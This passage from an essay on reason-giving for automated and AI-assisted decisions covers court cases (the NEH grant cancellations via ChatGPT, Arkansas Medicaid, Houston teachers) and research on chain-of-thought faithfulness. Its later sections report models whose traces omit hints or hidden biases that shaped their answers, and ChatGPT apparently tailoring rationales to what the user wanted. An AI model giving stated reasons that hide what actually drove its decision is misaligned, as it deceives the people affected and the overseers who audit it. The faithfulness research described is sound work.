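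Many American scholars think the duty has made rulemaking slow and expensive, which they call ossification. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity wrote that an agency preparing an important rule usually hires many consultants and spends at least a year of one employee's time on the impact analysis alone. According to Phillips and Moffa, the average rule has grown since the 1970s from about two pages to ten in the government's official journal. Caputo points to the 2024 limit on fine particles in the air. To change that one number, the EPA took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

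Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the complaint in 2012 by measuring how many rules federal officials issued between 1950 and 1990, and how fast. They concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was "mixed and relatively weak". Richard Pierce published a reply whose title began "Rulemaking Ossification Is Real".

Both sides could be partly right. Most rules are routine, so an average over thousands of them could stay steady even if a few important ones became much harder to finish. A count of completed rules also leaves out those that agencies never started because they dreaded the work, or replaced with informal guidance and case-by-case decisions. Describing only the most notorious delays, though, does not show that reasons-giving caused them. The particle limit affected power plants, factories and public health across the country, so it would have been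 controversial under any procedure.

AI could make the writing cheap, but not the checking, and a successor would still have to find the important page among thousands.

Scholars disagree about whether long explanations are worth keeping. Phillips and Moffa would prefer short public statements, as the Administrative Procedure Act seems to require, with agencies using internal memos and emails to show a court what they were thinking at the time. Kevin Stack, whom they cite for the opposing view, argues that the public can learn from a long explanation what a rule means and how to apply it. Stack's point matters more to an official who has to decide new cases under an old rule. But the emails might reveal what really worried the staff, and a good archive would keep both the explanation and the emails. However, staff may write less candidly if they expect judges to read their emails.

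### Reasons by the hundred million

The European Union already requires more statements of reasons than any court could review. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, such as a social network, to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes their posts or restricts their accounts. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts the company relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. Online platforms must also remove personal data from their statements and send them to a public database run by the European Commission.

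The EU's DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted about 353 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms in its first 100 days, or around 40 a second. The platforms can clearly produce reasons in bulk, which answers the old objection that explaining every decision would take too much time.

The quality of the statements is much less impressive. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that X had the most inconsistencies, particularly about automated moderation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their separate transparency reports, yet their statements in the database marked no action as fully automated. Those statements therefore cannot show how much of their moderation was automated, and any overall share calculated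 from the database has the same problem. The mismatch might come from different definitions rather than dishonesty, but a reader of the database cannot tell.

Much of a statement consists of choices from fixed lists, which makes statements easy to count but not very informative. Of 25 statements that Brandes examined, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories with the platforms' terms and conditions, in an attempt to recover some of the missing detail. This could help researchers work out which clause a platform probably applied, but it can't confirm the answer, because nobody recorded the clause at the time.

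The database was built for public oversight, so it would be unfair to judge it as an archive for successors. Researchers can learn a good deal from it about how moderation differs between platforms. But if a platform's new safety team wanted to know why its predecessor's software had removed thousands of posts about a particular drug, the public entries would give only a category and perhaps a stock sentence, without the posts themselves. The team would need the platform's private records, and the database gives the platform little incentive to keep good ones.

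### When staff work around the record

Laws that require records also change the work the records describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online from 21 countries. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the changes were good. One respondent said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others mentioned better compliance and efficiency.

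But 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some employees disliked the monitoring and became less active at work, while others lacked the technical skill to keep the records properly. One respondent described people changing information en masse to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues warn that staff may also adjust the timing of records, interpret events generously, leave things out or falsify entries. They present these as possibilities and did not count how often they happen.

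The survey is modest evidence. The respondents described their own workplaces, most had no more than five years' experience, and people who keep records badly may not admit it to a researcher. Most of the organisations kept records to monitor or improve their own systems rather than to satisfy a court. Still, the reversed changes are a useful warning, because the version the auditors saw would have misled a successor who relied on it.

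Locking each record when the system makes the decision would prevent that trick, but people could still influence what goes into the record. If a manager pays bonuses for refusals with "complete" reasons, the system's operators may configure it to fill every box.

Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish records that a system makes automatically from those that need a person's input, such as the reason for changing a program. Nearly nine in ten of the organisations recorded some information automatically, and almost half also recorded some by hand. The county's log was automatic. If somebody changed the system's instructions in its third year, only that person could have recorded why, and a rushed employee is likely to skip a field that nobody reads.

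### Where no court will review the decision

American immigration courts and their appeal board make nearly 300,000 final decisions each year, while the federal courts of appeals issue roughly 5,000 rulings on such cases, according to *Remand and Dialogue* (2021). Fewer than one in fifty decisions therefore receives a ruling from an outside judge. The cases that are appealed are also not a representative sample. Research cited in the paper found that more than half of immigrants with lawyers appeal when they lose before an immigration judge, compared with only 3% of those without lawyers.

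Courts can increase their influence by asking an agency for a general answer. In 2006 a federal appeals court sent a case back for the immigration appeal board to define "child abuse" in an opinion that would bind later cases, and the board did so in 2008. Someone without a lawyer could then benefit from a lawsuit someone else had brought. A remand to an AI's operator could work the same way if the operator had to correct the system's instructions as well as the single decision, but in either setting someone has to bring the first case.

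The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. Some benefits of giving reasons do not require severe consequences. Tetlock's volunteers thought more carefully because they expected to face an interviewer, even though the interviewer could not overturn their verdict. Organisations also keep some records to find faults in their own systems.

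Other benefits depend on someone having the power to cancel the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission replaced its mistaken reasons in *Chenery*, and the Department of Transportation reconsidered airbags, only after courts had rejected their first explanations. A ban on late reasons also has little force unless someone can refuse to accept them. If nobody has that power, an operator can treat an inadequate explanation as a paperwork problem and keep the decision in force while discussing how to improve the form.

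The Digital Services Act provides a partial substitute when private companies make the decisions. A user can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. A fine that large could get a company's attention, but it does not restore a removed post. A successful complaint does, but the user has to notice the mistake and care enough to pursue it.

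Random inspection would not depend on complaints. Suppose 2% of the county's refusals contained no usable reason. An inspector who drew 150 refusals at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation would be much the same whether the county had issued 5,000 refusals or 500,000, so a small office could watch a very large system. To notice the change in the third year, the inspector would also have to compare samples from different years and look separately at the self-employed. Ideally the inspector would do this every few months, while the people who configured the system still remembered what they had changed.

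Inspectors would need a power comparable to vacatur. A refusal without an adequate reason could lapse, and a human official would then have to decide the application again within a month. If a sample contained too many such refusals, the system could lose its authority to refuse anyone until its operator fixed the problem. The county could write these terms into its contract with the supplier and withhold payment when the system fails. When a company uses AI to choose suppliers or schedule repairs, there may be no outsider with a right to sue. Its board could give internal auditors the same power as the inspectors, provided that the managers who run the system cannot choose the sample or dismiss the auditors.

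Caputo would keep courts involved but have them defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can support thousands of decisions, so this takes far less work than reviewing each one. An audit is less useful to a successor who wants to understand a particular refusal, because a system can pass a test of average accuracy without recording any reasons. To address this, the audit would have to cover the records too.

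Even in a well-designed inspection, inspectors may well pass a reason that is specific and fluent but false, though they can fairly easily recognise one that is missing or vague. If the system's authority depends on passing inspection, its operators have an incentive to make the reasons read well, whether or not they are true.

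## How courts have treated decisions made with algorithms and AI

An American judge has read many reasons that a language model wrote for a government decision, and she found some of them absurd. The case concerned humanities grants that the government cancelled in 2025. Most of what happened became known only because the plaintiffs forced officials to hand over their files. Earlier cases about simpler algorithms show other ways in which the reasons for a decision can go missing.

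### A thousand grants and one question

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching. Its chair normally awards a grant only after experts have reviewed the application and a council of private citizens has made a recommendation. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees learned by email that their grants, together worth over $100 million, had been cancelled. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and others sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

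In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office the President had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project before. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable".

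Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet, always with the same prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" (about twenty words), starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding "a brief explanation". He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

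One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". ChatGPT also classed a history of how plastics companies had lobbied city officials as DEI. That answer described the lobbying, ended with the tag "#DEI" and ran well over the length limit. ChatGPT counted a medical humanities course at Georgetown University as DEI because it would improve the well-being of students preparing for careers in health.

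Fox copied these answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists of grants to cancel. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government cancelled solely because they were labeled DEI. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, including projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

### What the letters left out

The grantees saw none of this. They received a form letter that gave several reasons, none of which mentioned DEI. The government's internal files told a different story:

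| | Letter to the grantee | Files produced in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The grant no longer fitted the agency's priorities, broke its own terms and stood in the way of the President's agenda | For most grants, a "Yes" under DEI and a sentence from ChatGPT |
| Decision-maker | Michael McDonald, the acting chair, whose name was at the bottom | Fox and Cavanaugh, who chose the grants, wrote the letters and typed McDonald's name |
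| Evidence | None | A short description of each project |
| Comparison with other grants | None | Lists of what to cancel and what to keep, with ChatGPT's answers for many grants |

The letters accused more than a thousand scholars and institutions of breaking the terms of their grants, but nobody had checked whether they had. A later official who relied on the letters would have wrongly concluded that the grantees were in breach.

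The government at first produced 27 documents and told the court that they were the complete administrative record. In December 2025 McMahon found that these documents did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. She held that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered "directly or indirectly", and she let the grantees demand more. About 3,700 further documents followed, which showed for the first time the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The court released some of the material in March 2026, including DOGE's spreadsheet, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

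These files changed the result on whether DOGE had the authority to act. In July 2025, before the grantees had seen the files, the judge thought they would probably win on free speech but that they had not shown DOGE lacked authority. By May 2026 she was sure it lacked authority. In an especially damaging email, McDonald asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no real connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected the request.

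McDonald was the official who had supposedly made all of these decisions, but he did not know that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and he did not think AI was a suitable way to choose which grants to end. Questioned under oath, he disagreed with several of the rationales. He also could not explain why one grant, for encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the revolutionary era, had survived when others like it had not. A successor would have learned more about the reasons from the spreadsheet than from him.

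The spreadsheet also made it possible to compare similar cases. One project would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI on the ground that it recognised their contributions. Another offered war literature to veterans and others in West Texas, and ChatGPT labelled it not DEI, with the explanation "This initiative focuses on veterans." Both explanations were bad, but by comparing them McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity had made the difference, which she could not have seen from two identical letters. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a useful explanation should be able to answer, among other questions, why similar cases came out differently.

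The comparison still does not prove how ChatGPT reached either answer. McMahon suspected that it had inferred what Fox wanted and produced rationales to suit. That could be true of many answers, but the "no" for West Texas shows that ChatGPT did not agree every time. Her ruling didn't depend on how the answers were produced, because Fox had adopted them, but anyone who wanted to keep using the method or repair it would need to know.

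The files were far from complete. A few hundred of the cancelled grants had no DEI label, so the judge had to infer the reason for cancelling them from other evidence, including a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" and McDonald's testimony that the aim was "a clean slate". Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some messages were gone. The judge refused to penalise the government for the missing messages because she saw no proof that the men had meant to keep evidence from the court, and because the grantees had won without them. A court needs only enough evidence to decide the case, but an official trying to rebuild the programme might also want to know what else the men had discussed.

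### Whose classifications were they?

The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, holding that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and used the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, but neither he nor the lawyers could point to any grant he had kept because he disagreed with them.

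She gave three grounds for her judgment. First, the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because they penalised private scholars for views the government disliked and for their association with the previous administration. Second, they violated the guarantee of equal protection, because they singled out grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Third, Congress had never given DOGE power over NEH grants.

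The ruling did not rest on arbitrary-and-capricious review. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court suggest that many Administrative Procedure Act claims about cancelled grants belong instead in the court that hears money claims against the government. McMahon left the question open because winning on it would have gained the grantees nothing more. Many of the rationales would probably have failed the *State Farm* test, since it is hard to find a rational connection between a history of plastics and diversity policy. But the case does not establish whether a court will treat a sentence written by an AI as an agency's statement of reasons, or what such a sentence would have to contain.

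Her December ruling on the record may be more useful for that purpose. If the administrative record includes everything the decision-makers considered, even indirectly, it should include the prompt they used and the answers they got. But other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and this one came only after the government had handed over an incomplete file.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters and give them no effect, but she did not order it to pay anyone. NEH may still end a particular grant on lawful grounds, which would be a new decision with its own reasons, like the one Nielsen could have made on DACA. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, the day before its deadline, according to ACLS (2026). ACLS urged grantees to keep applying for reinstatement because the ruling remained in force during the appeal. An appeals court could decide the case on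 jurisdiction or on DOGE's authority without addressing ChatGPT.

### Care hours in Arkansas and teachers' scores in Houston

In Arkansas, the officials responsible for an algorithm could not explain its results to the people affected. In 2016 the state changed how it set the hours of help that disabled people received at home under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Under the new system they filled in a long questionnaire, and a program used the answers to place each person in a group with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. People who asked for the reasons behind their results were told little more than that the computer had decided.

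In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. During the lawsuits, lawyers also learned from questioning the people behind the system that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy.

This program was fairly simple and did not use a language model. Somebody with the completed questionnaire and the rules could have worked out the result by hand and noticed that a diagnosis was missing, but nobody in the department had that job. Replacing an opaque AI with a simple formula would therefore preserve the reasons for a decision only if some official also understood the formula and could apply it to an individual case.

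Houston's school district used a private company's program to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. Teachers knew what their scores meant but could not check them, because the company kept its method secret. The district did not verify the scores, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that being unable to check their scores denied them a fair procedure. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

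The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. It would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everybody else's results. The county's officials could face the same difficulty if their AI system had ranked applicants against one another for a limited sum of money, because correcting one applicant's income might move another below the cutoff. To reverse such a decision, a successor would need the data for the whole group and a working copy of the program, as well as the reasons given to one person.

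### Programs that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed public bodies to decide individual cases by algorithm alone, but only because of safeguards, including the right to have an official review the case. The body in charge must understand the algorithm and every change to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

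The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result on narrower grounds in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the national law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions about the directive to the Court of Justice. The directive requires governments to use "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that such systems can be too opaque for anyone to tell why a program flagged a particular passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective way to challenge the result in court.

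The Court had practical grounds for concern. Figures for 2018 and 2019 indicated that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were false matches when an official checked them. The Court required a person to check each match individually before the authorities act on it, which is part of the wider argument over human involvement.

Neither ruling obviously prohibits the use of a present-day language model. Such a model usually stays the same until its supplier releases a new version, so it does not revise its own rules in the sense the judges meant. But an AI system that keeps notes on past cases and consults them in new ones could gradually change how it decides cases without any update. The county's system might have begun to treat self-employed applicants as suspect in this way after a few early cases of fraud. Even a model that never changes could fail the French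 requirement, because the body using it might be unable to explain in detail how the model handled a particular person's application.

Both rulings would help a successor in one respect. If a human must approve every change to the rules, somebody at least has a chance to write down the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change, which they would not have if the system drifted on its own.

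### The ten-euro phone contract

The fullest European account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a mobile phone contract in Austria. A phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and she asked for it. The Austrian authorities and courts agreed that she was entitled to more than Dun & Bradstreet had given her, but when she tried to enforce this, the city of Vienna said the company had already done enough. A Viennese court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

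In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that a company cannot meet the duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. Neither would be concise and intelligible enough for the woman to understand the decision and contest it. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could tell which of her personal data it had used and how.

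The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company had marked her down for moving house three times in two years, for example, it could tell her that she would have passed with one move. She could then check whether the record of three moves was correct, or object that two of them were for work. A person given this kind of explanation learns what to dispute, but not what justifies the rule. She would still not know why the company thought that people who move house frequently fail to pay their phone bills.

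The formula would be useless to the customer, but an engineer who took over the system could run it on old cases, test what happened when an input changed and look for mistakes like those in Arkansas. The short explanation would be more useful to an official handling the woman's complaint. A record that has to serve both readers needs the plain account and the technical material, and it has to identify the version of the model that produced the score. If the company has since replaced that model, a description of the new one would not explain the procedure it applied.

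In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court also held that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, but national law may not settle that balance in advance for every case.

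Courts elsewhere have dealt with secrecy differently. The French Council held that if a public body cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. The Houston judge thought the right remedy for teachers was to overturn the district's policy and leave the company's secrets intact. The EU's solution is more flexible because it lets the company keep using its method while an independent body examines it. But the examination happens only if someone complains, and the authority sees what the company chooses to provide. A public body that expects to eventually take the work back in-house would do better to secure access to the method in its contract before the system makes its first decision.

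### Points that no court has settled

The judges in these disputes did not accept that using a machine relieved an organisation of its duty to the person affected. The Arkansas department could not shift that duty to its software, nor could the Houston district shift it to its supplier. In the American cases, though, much of what the courts learned came from people who were still available to answer questions, and officials who take over years later may have nobody to ask. Fox described his method under oath, and the Arkansas errors surfaced when lawyers questioned those responsible.

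McMahon held the government responsible for classifications that officials had copied into their own lists. The county would probably also be responsible for a refusal that its system sent out by itself, since the county had put the system into use. It is less clear whether the sentence sent with the refusal would count as the county's reason, because no official would have chosen that reason or even read it. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court might hold the county to that sentence anyway, or it might decide that the county had given no reason. The courts in these cases did not have to decide which.

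Courts also have not said how long an agency must keep prompts, outputs and old versions of a model, or whether it owes such a record to anyone other than the people affected and the judges who hear their claims. Those who went to court included grantees, patients, teachers, a human rights group and a phone customer, but no official trying to work out what a predecessor's system had done.

The NEH rationales were also unusually easy to criticise. Fox asked for about twenty words on a term he had not defined, and the results were often silly enough for a judge to reject immediately. If he had asked a current model for a page on each grant, with a definition of DEI and a discussion of the grant's merits, he would probably have received hundreds of sensible-looking statements. The constitutional violations would have remained, because McMahon held that the labels' accuracy made no difference,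 but the statements' faults would have been much harder to spot. No court has yet decided what to do when an AI gives a well-written reason that had little to do with its answer.

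## Whether an AI's stated reason is its actual reason

Suppose the county's AI system refuses a self-employed applicant and immediately stores the reason "accounts cover only nine months". Nobody can substitute a better reason later. But the system may have refused her because of her postcode, and might have done so even if she had provided five years of accounts. The stored reason would then be a post hoc rationalisation, even though it was recorded at the time of the decision.

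Ping argues in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* that under *Chenery*, an agency's model should ideally describe the steps it actually took from input to output. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* compares a model's unreliable account of itself to pretext. In the census case, internal papers and testimony exposed the pretext. An AI system has no emails to colleagues that could reveal its actual reasons, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments on the system.

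### Three texts that could serve as the reason

An agency could fill the "reasons" field of a decision record by asking the model, after it refuses an application, why it did so. The model would reread the application and its own answer and write a likely explanation. That explanation may draw on some of the same internal calculations as the refusal, but the process doesn't guarantee that. The agency could instead save the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers, or a summary of the trace, which is all that some AI companies show their customers. The summary, which a second model may have written, can also leave out reasons.

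*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's reasoning can precede its answer without causing it, so a reasoning trace is not reliable evidence just because it comes first. To check, the researchers cut a trace short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twelve, the last ten probably did not determine it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes replacing a single statement in the trace with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant to it.

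How much the trace matters seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the trace when the problem takes more computation. A model may need written steps to finish a long proof, but it probably doesn't need them to recognize an application like the ones people usually refuse. If so, traces could be least reliable for the routine decisions that agencies make most often.

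Explanations given after the answer also have some value. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations helped readers predict a model's answers to related yes-or-no questions. When the reader was another AI, explanations given after the answer raised its accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 30. With a stronger AI as the reader, the gains were 16 and 15 points. The explanations came from fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison may not hold for models with long reasoning traces.

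### Planting a hint

Most experiments on fidelity follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

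Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a rate below 20% for the same study. The unfaithful traces, which omitted the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an inspector should not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

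Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and size explained little of the difference. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
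| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |
| An automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |

The last row should worry an agency whose system consults its own past decisions, because the system might repeat an old mistake and give a reason that sounds new.

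A fidelity rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that more obvious hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the gap, so the higher rate does not show that traces became much more honest. Within Young's own data, a second way of judging the traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

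Whether one searches the trace or the final answer matters even more. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The questions only asked the models to choose an option, so there was little reason for a final answer to discuss the hint. Still, an agency that keeps the letter to the applicant but discards the trace may lose the only written sign of what influenced the decision.

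A government system would get much of its information from files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a set-up closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 recent open-weight models clues about what a user would like to hear. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had fetched, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

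In every model, the trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a fetched document rather than a user's message. The trace was also less likely to record the decision when the model had to infer the preference. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with documents than with messages. Instructing the model to name the source of each piece of information and how it shaped the answer did not reliably close this gap, so an agency cannot ensure complete records just by asking for them. The instruction narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the traces became less complete about users' messages.

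Hint tests are artificial, and some newer models ignore the hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentine salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, with an argument about hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second, wrongly, 126 times out of 200. In the example they print, it gave a different argument, that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

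Such systematic contradictions appeared in 13% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The Claude model did almost perfectly here despite doing badly on Anthropic's hint test. The two results are compatible because this test detects only strong, repeated contradictions, while the hint test detects omissions. Some contradictions may also not be evidence of a false stated reason, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls.

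### One sentence about religion

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the county's problem. It had Claude Sonnet 4 decide 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one sentence, which gave the applicant a majority or a minority religion. In one pair, neither response mentioned religion. The model rejected one version on the stated ground that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the stated ground that good credit outweighed the same debts.

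Overall, the model approved the minority version 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its responses cited religion as a consideration only 12.4% of the time.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many decisions changed. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the minority version won approval, and *c* the number in which only the majority version did. The effect size gives the difference between them. The significance test that the researchers used (McNemar's) gives a second equation, because their p-value of about 0.0000009 corresponds to a test statistic of about 24:

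b − c ≈ 0.037 × 2,500 ≈ 92

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) ≈ 24, so b + c ≈ 350

That makes *b* about 220 and *c* about 130. A preference for minority religions cannot explain the 130 changes in the other direction. Most of them probably came from chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same application. If chance produced about 130 changes each way, religion accounts for about 90 of the 220, though nobody can tell which ones.

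This is strong evidence for an auditor that the system had an unstated reason, but it gives a single applicant only a probability that the reason affected her case. To learn more, a tester would have to run both versions of her application many times.

The stated reason may still have been true, since high debts may well have counted against every applicant who had them. But debts could not explain why two people with the same debts got different answers, and a reader with only one of the two files would not have noticed the difference.

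### Changing the factor that the record cites

The same technique can test a reason in the record. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factors identified as decisive in the trace and checking whether the new answer is the one the trace implied. The county's tester would add three months of accounts to the self-employed applicant's file and run it 30 times. If refusals fell from 27 to 2, the stated reason would have good support. If they fell only to 26, something else probably decided the case. The tester should also change a factor that supposedly did not matter, such as the postcode, and check that the number of refusals stays about the same.

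Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of investigation in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described a function in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and minimum. When the investigating AI renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model. A full investigation cost one or two dollars, so an agency could afford to test a sample of its decisions.

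The method can mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the applicant's accounts were too short and her savings were also above the limit. Adding the missing accounts would not change the refusal, even though the short accounts were a sufficient ground for it. The tester has to change each factor separately and both together. Kirstjen Nielsen's three "independently sufficient" reasons for ending DACA would have posed the same difficulty.

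Changing only one thing is also hard. Adding three more months of accounts, for example, might also reveal a seasonal business or a late tax payment. In the loan and hiring experiments, a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors because the edits also altered something else. Testing also misses any influence that nobody thinks to look for.

A successor can run the test only on the old system, with the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same documents. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the four officials can test only its replacement, so somebody has to run the tests while the system is still in use.

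### Does the stated reason predict the next decision?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that is closer to a successor's needs. They showed an AI reader a model's answer to one case, say whether a patient has heart disease, and asked it to predict the model's answer for a slightly different patient. The reader predicted once without the model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

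(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, the score is the 8-point gain divided by the largest possible gain, 25 points, or 32%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ran from 11% to 37%. Stated reasons therefore carry information about how a model decides, though a reader who saw only the hint experiments might doubt it. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models do not always repeat their own answers, but this explained less than half of it for the two models checked.

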